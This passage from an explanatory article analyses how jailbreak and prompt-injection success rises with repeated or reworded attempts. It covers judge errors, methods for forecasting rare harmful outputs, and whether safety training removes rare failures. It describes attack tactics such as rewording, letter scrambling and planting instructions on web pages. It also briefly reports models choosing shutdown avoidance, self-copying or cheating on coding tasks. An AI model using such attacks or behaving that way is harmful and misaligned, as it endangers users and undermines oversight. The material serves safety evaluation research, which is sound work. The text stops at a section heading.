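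Their training run gives a rough estimate of when training for pass@8 helps overall. Suppose a share s of requests gets eight checked attempts and the rest get one. Compared with the original model, training for pass@8 would change the overall success rate by 1.65s − 2.40(1 − s) percentage points, which is an improvement only if s is above about 59%.

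## How fast do harmful outputs and successful attacks mount up with repeated attempts?

The pass@k formula also applies when the "success" is a harmful answer. Here p is the per-query harm probability, the chance that one answer to a given query is harmful. For the developer, a safe outcome requires all k answers to be harmless, and the chance of that is pass^k with a harmless answer as the success. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of refusing it 100 times in a row.

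Security researchers usually report the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attack goals for which a judge accepts at least one of up to k responses. Because it counts goals rather than responses, ASR@100 would be 100% even if only one of the 100 responses for each goal were harmful.

### Repeating a query and varying it

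An attacker can send the same query again and rely on random sampling for a different answer. In that case p stays fixed and the usual formula applies. The attacker can also send k different inputs in pursuit of one goal. Each input then has its own success probability, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of reaching the goal is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_k)

If the attacker learns from each failure, the later probabilities depend on the earlier results, and the formula no longer holds.

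Rewording a harmful query can raise the chance of a harmful answer far more than repeating it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated p for every version using importance sampling, which needs far fewer samples than waiting for harmful answers to appear. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, p was about 1 in 8 million for the original and 28% for the most harmful rewording. Sending the original 1,000 times would produce a harmful answer about 0.01% of the time, while sending each rewording once would do so at least 28% of the time. The 28% figure comes from the worst of 25 versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording.

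### Harmful answers to unchanged queries

Angell and colleagues also tested repeated queries without a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They used 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. Five open models with safety training each answered every query 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of more than 15 million answers. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of queries with at least one harmful answer.

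| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of queries with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models.

The first column is not quite ASR@1 because its answers are greedy, meaning the model takes the most probable token at every step. The two columns therefore differ in decoding method as well as in the number of answers. The difference in decoding probably explains little of the rise. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested two of these models and two others at four temperatures, and found the lowest rate of full compliance with harmful requests at temperature 1.0.

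The ranking of the models also changed with k. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per query. As with the pass@k crossover, this can happen when one model has a fairly high p on a few queries and the other has a tiny p on many. The second model is then safer against someone who asks once or twice but riskier against someone who runs a script overnight.

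Even if all 10,000 of a model's answers to a query are harmless, the probability p of a harmful answer could still be as high as 0.03% at the 95% confidence level. So the 82% of queries on which Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer may include many with a small risk of one.

For a service with many users, the number of harmful answers matters as well as the chance of getting any. The average number is k × p, so it keeps growing in proportion to k even after the chance of at least one has approached 100%. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That would produce one harmful answer a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on a given day.

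These figures come from single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason before answering. They also depend on the accuracy of the judge.

### Refusals that change with the random seed

A few samples are enough to show that refusals are inconsistent. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 20 responses per prompt from each model. A random seed is a number that determines a program's random draws, so changing it gives a new sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 responses. At a temperature of 1.0, 12% to 24% did so across the five seeds.

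Some of these changes are not safety failures, because the responses only moved between a refusal and a heavily qualified answer. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. It is also less clear that a model should refuse requests for copyrighted text, which were by far the least stable group. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

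The judge was inconsistent too. For 154 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave identical responses with all five seeds at a temperature of zero, but the judge's labels for those responses differed on 9 of the prompts.

A single response from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Larsen recommends one sample per prompt at a temperature of zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten when the samples come from several temperatures. These sample sizes are sensible for finding out what a model usually does, but the majority label leaves out the rare failures that ASR@k is meant to measure. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, a single response matches the majority label, refusal, 95% of the time, but someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

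Larsen also calculates how many queries an attacker would need. The median was two among the 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one compliant response. This makes attacks look easier than they are, because it leaves out the other 87% of combinations. It also leaves out most prompts that fail only rarely. If p is 1 in 1,000, a compliant response appears among 20 samples only 2% of the time.

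### How judging errors accumulate

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the result of repeated sampling depends on the judge. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, a 2023 model, and sampled 100 responses to each at a temperature of 0.8. The table compares the results for 100 responses with those for a single response.

| Method of judging | ASR@1 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
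| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Language model that grades the content | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | not reported | about 42% |

The keyword check counted a response as a success if it contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases. At least one of the 100 responses to each request passed, but some of those that passed were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request. The model that graded content was stricter because it checked whether the response was specific and convincing.

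The person who read the responses had no fixed criteria, and nobody has independently checked the content grader on this task. But the two estimates are fairly close, and both are far above the 0% for a single response. Repeated attempts therefore seem to have exposed some real failures, though only about half as many as the keyword check implied.

A judge that flags harmless answers as harmful inflates ASR@k, just as a verifier that accepts wrong answers inflates pass@k. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a 1% error rate would produce a false success on 39.5% of goals with 50 attempts each.

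Suppose a benchmark has 100 queries. On ten of them, the model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, and on the other 90 it never does. The judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags each harmless one with probability f, independently of the others.

| k | True ASR@k | Measured, f = 0.1% | Measured, f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 18.5% | 67.0% |
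| 1,000 | 10.0% | 66.9% | 100% |

At k = 100 and f = 1%, the ten risky queries contribute almost exactly 10 percentage points. Each of the other 90 has a 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4% chance of at least one false alarm, so together they add 57 points. A judge with f = 0.1% looks nearly perfect when tested on single answers, but by k = 1,000 it makes the model appear almost seven times as vulnerable as it is.

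Harmful answers that the judge misses affect the result less when k is large. If the judge catches only half of them at random, this effectively halves p, and about twice as many samples give the same result. But more samples do not help if the judge always misses a certain kind of harm.

False alarms could affect the results for 10,000 samples as well. If the judge had wrongly flagged one in every 7,400 harmless answers, spread evenly over the queries, these errors alone would have produced the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Under the same assumption, the false alarm rate for Olmo-3-7B cannot have been much above 2 in 100,000, or the judge would have flagged more than 17.9% of the queries. The rate could still be higher for Llama, which may produce more of the odd or confused answers that mislead a judge.

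A person could check this by reading the flagged answers to each query that counts as a failure, stopping at the first one that is actually harmful. If the judge is mostly right, that would mean reading a few hundred answers for Llama-3.1-8B rather than millions.

The judge and the number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models, and one averaged a 96.0% success rate under the keyword check but 2.7% under the content grader. In a separate test on one model, an attack with a single response per goal succeeded on 32% of goals, and another with up to 25 responses succeeded on 64%. When each was allowed five responses, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The lower limit also cut the second attack's separate searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

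### Prompt injection by number of attempts

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides a malicious instruction in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. A program can often check whether the attack worked, for example by testing whether the agent sent a file it should not have. Anthropic reports success rates by number of attempts in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

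For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, the security firm Gray Swan ran the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, using attacks that had already worked against several models. The card shows the results in charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100.

If every target were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a rate of 4.7% per attempt would give

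- after 10 attempts: 1 − 0.953^10 = 38%
- after 100 attempts: 1 − 0.953^100 = 99%

The actual figure after 100 attempts is 36 points lower. Some targets must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and this spread in difficulty slows the rise in success, as it does for pass@k on mathematics benchmarks. Suppose attacks never work on 37% of targets and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on the rest. The success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, very close to the reported ones. Three success rates are too few to establish the true distribution of difficulty, and attacks might still succeed on the 37% with more attempts or different methods.

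By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped this benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum to distinguish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer one, Indirect Prompt Injection, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The last column of the table shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if every target were equally vulnerable.

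| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The risk again rises more slowly than it would if all targets were equally vulnerable. For Claude Opus 5, the difference is so small that rounding in the single-attempt rate could explain much of it.

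The two cards differ in their attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts, so their single-attempt rates, 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 0.2% for Opus 5, don't show how much the risk from a single attempt changed between the models.

Tests with the same name can also differ. Both cards report attacks on coding agents by Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan keeps improving. When the models used extended thinking (reasoning before the answer) and Shade had 200 attempts, its success rate was 10.0% against Opus 4.5 and 32.5% against Opus 5. Shade may have become stronger between the two tests, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 is easier to attack. Comparisons within one card are safer. In one such comparison, Anthropic reports that Shade breached 23 of 40 coding scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 13 of 40 with Opus 5.

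### Risk concentrated in a few targets

The results for Opus 5 show the unevenness more directly, because they give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These figures are for extended thinking without additional safeguards. The last column again assumes equal risk.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Scenarios breached at equal risk |
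|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 40 |

In the computer-use tests, where the agent operates a graphical interface, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. In web browsing, attacks worked more than 40% of the time in the 11 vulnerable scenarios, so few individual scenarios had a rate near the 3.70% average.

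The two measures can also differ on how much safer one model is than another. In web browsing without safeguards, attacks succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5 as against Claude Sonnet 5 (3.70% against 0.93%), but they breached a similar number of scenarios, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5.

Some targets resist repeated attacks even when the average success rate is high. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every target had the same 17.8% chance of being breached on each attempt, practically all of them would have been breached long before the 200th.

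The right measure depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who can try repeatedly against one system cares about the success rate on that system, which may be far from the average. If someone plants an instruction on a public web page, thousands of agents may read it, and the expected number compromised is the number that read it multiplied by the instruction's success rate. Anthropic considers 200 attempts at a known scenario generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how their target is set up, and they risk detection with each attempt.

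A safeguard can reduce the success rate of single attempts without helping much against a persistent attacker. In computer-use tests for Anthropic's earlier card, safeguards cut the single-attempt success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking from 14.2% to 9.1%. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them, a small rise that is probably due to chance. If each attempt succeeds 9% of the time, 200 attempts are almost certain to include a success, so a reduction from 14% makes no practical difference.

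Safeguards that stop nearly every attempt help even at large k. For Opus 5 with extended thinking, filters that look for injected instructions in the material the agent reads cut the number of breached coding scenarios from 13 to 4. In web browsing, the filters and a second check on the agent's actions cut the number of breached scenarios from 11 to zero. The browsing test covered 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, so zero breaches is still compatible with breaches in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

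## How can behaviour too rare to appear in testing be estimated?

If a model gives no harmful answer in 300 samples, the 95% upper bound on its harm probability is still about 1%. The bound is the value of p at which n harmless samples in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To push the bound down to one in a million, a developer would need about three million harmless samples in a row.

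If the risk of a harmful answer is one in a million, a test of 300 samples will find no harmful answers 99.97% of the time. In the earlier example of a service with a million queries a day, that risk led to one harmful answer a day on average. At the 1% upper bound, the same service would produce 10,000 a day.

The bound applies to only one query if all 300 samples are answers to that query. If each sample instead answers a separate query drawn at random from real use, the bound applies to the average p across that use, and a few queries could have a much higher p.

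### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query can have a small but measurable p even if the model never gives a harmful answer to it during testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast how high p will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set. The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each test query.
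2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S is the share of test queries with a score at least that high.
4. Set S to 1/N to find the score that only one query in N reaches, and convert it back to a probability, p_N.

Solving the equation for p_N gives a power law:

−log p_N = e^(b/a) × N^(1/a)

The slope a is negative, so −log p_N shrinks by the same factor each time N grows tenfold. If a = −8, that factor is 0.75. Suppose also that the top 1% of test queries have a p of at least one in a million.

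| Queries, N | p of the riskiest query in N | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 79 | forecast |

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above ψ is

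S = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/s)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/s) for large ψ

where μ and s set the location and spread. The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in ψ. They justify the choice of the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, which is a plausible reason but not a proof.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Most of the tests concerned instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and handling 9 biological agents. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to elicit the instructions. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or one of their base models would reply with a fixed sentence containing them. Each measurement takes a single pass through the model because the probability of a sentence is the product of its token probabilities.

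They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against held-out queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The log-normal method fits a curve to all the test queries instead of only the ten riskiest.

| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
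| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row uses the probability of a key word in the sentence, given the words before it, because few full sentences had a high enough p.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means forecasts of the highest p were wrong by a factor of about 50. But 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% were within a factor of ten.

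The Gumbel method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for the key word anywhere in them. Forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the task was easier because p was much higher and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. When p was below 0.5 for every test query but above 0.5 for a later one, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

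They also forecast misaligned actions, using 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average. On questions where no test prompt had pushed that probability above 0.5, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal method. A model's choice between two options may not reflect what it would do in a longer task.

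The longest forecasts went from 100 queries to 90,000, or nearly three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude. In a related experiment on choosing models for automated attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they extended further.

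### Predicting success over many attempts

An attacker may also make many attempts at the same harmful request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict ASR@k at large k from a smaller number of attempts per request, n. They assume that p follows a Beta(α, β) distribution across requests. The probability of c successes in n attempts at one request is then

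C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

Feng and colleagues fit a Beta-Binomial distribution, choosing the α and β that make the observed counts across all requests most probable. A request with no successes is then evidence of a low p, without forcing p to be zero.

As with unsolved problems in pass@k, the share of requests that resist every attempt falls roughly as k^(−α). This gives the forecast

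ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α

One attack in their tests randomly scrambles the letters of a request and changes their capitalisation. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fit gave α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The average success rate of a single attempt is then 0.37 / (0.37 + 2.14) ≈ 15%, and ASR@100 is about 77%. For 1,000 attempts, the formula gives

1 − 0.23 × (100/1,000)^0.37 ≈ 0.90

The measured rate was 92.6%.

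Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models with two judges, using 159 harmful requests. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates and then predicted ASR@1000 from 100 of those attempts. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, and the largest was 6. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate.

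By comparison, the plug-in method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, has an average error of 12.04 points. It is a weak baseline because it gives a request that fails all 100 test attempts no chance of ever succeeding, and treats nearly every other request as certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. It therefore predicts almost no rise in success after the test ends.

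The method forecasts only one order of magnitude ahead here, and the successes were not rare. In every combination, more than half of the requests had succeeded at least once within 100 attempts. If a test contains no successes, the best fit puts p at practically zero for every request, so the forecast is zero for any k.

The Beta assumption also implies that every request will eventually succeed if it is tried enough times. The model with 37% unbreakable targets, which fitted Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, predicts that the success rate will still be 63% after 1,000 attempts. A Beta distribution that matches the results for one and 100 attempts predicts 84%. Those two results alone can't distinguish the models, but the Beta distribution predicts 27.5% after ten attempts, when the actual rate was 33.6%, so the first model fits better. Feng and colleagues describe an extension of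 the Beta model that adds a share of unbreakable requests.

### Sampling from a riskier model

Importance sampling makes rare answers more frequent and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more often. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to query x, and q(y|x) the probability under the altered one. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge considers y harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from m samples of the altered model is

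p ≈ (1/m) × sum over samples of h(y) × π(y|x) / q(y|x)

Its expected value is the sum over all answers of q × h × π/q. The q cancels, leaving p, the total probability of harmful answers under the original model.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability p = 0.0001, the altered model does so 10% of the time, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model are then harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate of p is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 13% of p. Matching that precision with the original model would require more than 500,000 samples, and 500 samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful answer.

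The saving is smaller in practice because the weights vary. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but they may differ greatly from those the original model would give. A few samples with large weights can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models flattered users or made up facts, although it was tested on only 20 questions for each.

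The estimates were checked against 10,000 direct samples per query, but only for queries where at least one sample was harmful. The check therefore provides little evidence of accuracy when p is far below one in 10,000. In that range, the estimate could be much too low if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original can give, and the samples might show no sign of the problem.

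### The effect of rewording a query

Angell and colleagues used these more efficient estimates in the rewording experiment described earlier. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion for the original to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The first figure is too small to confirm by direct sampling, but Angell and colleagues checked the general effect on 100 queries. The table shows the share of queries that produced a harmful answer within 100 samples.

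| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Angell and colleagues think the rewordings generally mean the same as the originals, though some make the request sound more innocent. In one, the user no longer mentions wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund.

A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles the same request from other users. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating p for many queries and using the results to predict the risk from new ones. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of N new queries has a higher p is

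1 − F(τ)^N

For example, if 1% of test queries have a p above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. The formula worked well when they used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the rest. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every "new" query was a variant of one they had already tested. The formula also can't predict a p higher than any in the test, whereas the Gumbel method can.

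### Probabilities down to one in a billion

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's most probable next token, in cases where this happens for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. At these rates, importance sampling over inputs often finds no such input and returns an estimate of zero. An alternative method recombines parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent, which avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

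One method, a form of multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. After each threshold, the algorithm discards the samples that failed and generates new ones near those that passed. If a tenth of the current samples pass at each of eight thresholds, the probability of passing them all is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million.

The best method depended on how much each kind of error mattered. When underestimates and overestimates mattered about equally, splitting did better on one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on a two-layer model. When underestimates mattered much more, the method that overestimates could do better. Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer it for that reason.

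These models are tiny, and the target is a single token rather than a harmful answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts other techniques from statistical physics, but its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, according to Angell and colleagues.

### Where the estimates fail

Each of these estimates applies to one model, one set of queries and one way of judging answers. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 1,000 belong to an unusual group with a p of 1% and the rest have almost no risk. The unusual group would produce about ten harmful answers, but a random test of 300 queries has a 74% chance of missing the group, and no curve fitted to the other queries would reveal it. The problem is worse if the test queries come from a benchmark instead of real use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries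 and later ones come from the same distribution, and Feng and colleagues warn that α and β may change with the set of requests.

Further training, a new system prompt or a different sampling temperature can also alter p, so an estimate made before the change may no longer hold. Repeating importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models, whereas the Beta-Binomial method needs only the model's answers.

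A judge's false alarms inflate ASR@k and limit how small a probability can be measured, because the estimate of p cannot fall much below the false alarm rate. Changing the judge can also shift ASR@k by more than the forecasting error. For the letter-scrambling attack on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other, while the forecasts were wrong by about one point in each case.

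The forecasts also don't cover attackers who learn from refusals. Neither Feng and colleagues' three attacks nor the simulated users in Jones and colleagues' study adapt in this way. Developers can search for the most effective queries, but Jones and colleagues point out that this may find failures too unlikely to occur in practice and miss ones that do. They also suggest tracking the highest p among real queries after release and updating the forecast as it changes, which would help when users or attackers start asking for things the original test did not cover.

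## Does training on single samples leave rare harmful behaviour in place?

Training on single samples probably leaves some rare harmful behaviour in place, although there appears to be no direct test. As described earlier, five models with safety training gave harmful answers to between 18% and 99.5% of test queries within 10,000 samples per query, so rare harmful behaviour can survive safety training as a whole. The reason is unclear, because the models went through several kinds of training, and more of the same training might have removed the remaining harmful behaviour.

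### How often training samples a rare failure

Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a harmful answer only when the model gives that answer during training. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a prompt harmfully, and a judge scores each answer as harmful or harmless. The probability that a group of eight rollouts contains a harmful answer is 1 − 0.9999^8, or about 1 in 1,250. In every other group, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO gets no signal. At that rate, 10,000 answers to the prompt after release have a 63% chance of including a harmful one.

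These numbers are illustrative, but real training runs can be shorter. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to be safer. Each run had 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Harmful prompts made up 40% of the training pool, so each model gave about 31,000 answers to them. If each of those prompts had a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole run would include only about three harmful answers.

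Larger groups would catch more failures but would not speed up the average update. We can calculate that update by treating "harmful" and "harmless" as two options with adjustable scores and giving harmless answers a reward of 1. Under the gradient formula used earlier, training lowers the harmful score by p(1 − p) and raises the harmless score by the same amount. When p is small, the log-odds of harm, log[p / (1 − p)], therefore fall by about 2p per unit of training, so 1/p grows by about 2.

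| Fall in harm probability | Units of training |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | 450 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 4,500 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 45,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as long as the one before. GRPO speeds up the decline by giving a lone failure in a group of eight an advantage of −2.65, but the same pattern holds once most groups contain no failure.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) observed this slowdown in a real language model. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, they trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete the phrase "This man is a" without toxic words. They limited the output to two tokens so they could calculate the total probability of a bad output exactly. Two standard algorithms, PPO and a version of REINFORCE, reduced that probability quickly at first but barely at all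 later in training.

### What a penalty for changing the model leaves behind

The penalty that keeps a model close to its reference copy can preserve rare harm even if training samples every possible answer. Let r(y) be the reward for answer y and β the weight of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model. This is a standard result, which Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, extend to other objectives. If every harmless answer has the same reward and every harmful one falls short of it by a gap Δ, training multiplies the odds of harm by e^(−Δ/β). They shrink but never reach zero.

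The table starts from a harm probability of 1% and shows what remains at the optimum.

| Reward gap ÷ penalty weight | Remaining harm probability | Chance of harm in 10,000 samples | Chance of harm in 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 49% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 0.5% | 37% |

The result depends on the ratio, which is far higher in some training runs. Lee and colleagues' main runs used rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.001, so the ratio could reach 1,000. By this formula, the optimal model would give practically no harmful answers that the judge clearly recognised. The trained models still gave some harmful answers, so they must have stopped well short of the optimum or produced harm that the judge did not recognise.

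### Why rare failures might disappear anyway

The sampling argument assumes that a group without a harmful answer provides no signal. That is true of pass-or-fail rewards, but a graded reward can distinguish a firm refusal from an answer that comes close to being harmful. When Lee and colleagues used a judge's estimated probability of harm as the reward, all answers received the same reward in 70% to 75% of the groups for harmful prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. When they rounded the estimates to a pass or fail, this rose to 92%.

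Sharpening could also remove rare harmful answers without sampling them, just as it can remove rare correct solutions in reasoning. Suppose a model gives the same refusal 99% of the time and one harmful answer 1% of the time. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them cuts the probability of harm to about 1 in 96 million. But if the refusals are spread evenly over 99 wordings, each is as likely as the harmful answer, and sharpening leaves the probability of harm at 1%. On a prompt that the model usually answers harmfully, sharpening makes harm more likely.

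More importantly, training on common failures may change behaviour on prompts that training never covered. If it lowered the log-odds of harm by the same amount on every prompt, it could reduce the probability of harm from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 on one prompt and from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000 on another. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to the second prompt would then fall from 63% to about 10%, even if training had never sampled a failure on it. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, attack success rates fell by similar factors at one attempt and at 15 attempts, as we would expect from such a shift, though the two models differ in many other ways.

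The best evidence for broad transfer comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution, then compared the result with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

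In a stricter test, the replacement data came only from health conversations, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The rewards also mattered. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the mixed-topic conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of the ten evaluations in that comparison improved significantly.

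The training also made the model harder to steer towards harm. A prompt to give bad medical advice cut the ordinary model's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336.

These results make it unlikely that safety training affects only the answers it samples. But they are average scores, which can improve even if the model keeps a small probability of responding harmfully to a few prompts. The model scored a perfect 1.000 on an evaluation of emotional reliance, but it could still fail in rare cases. Training can also generalise in harmful ways. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained to write insecure code began to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

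### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

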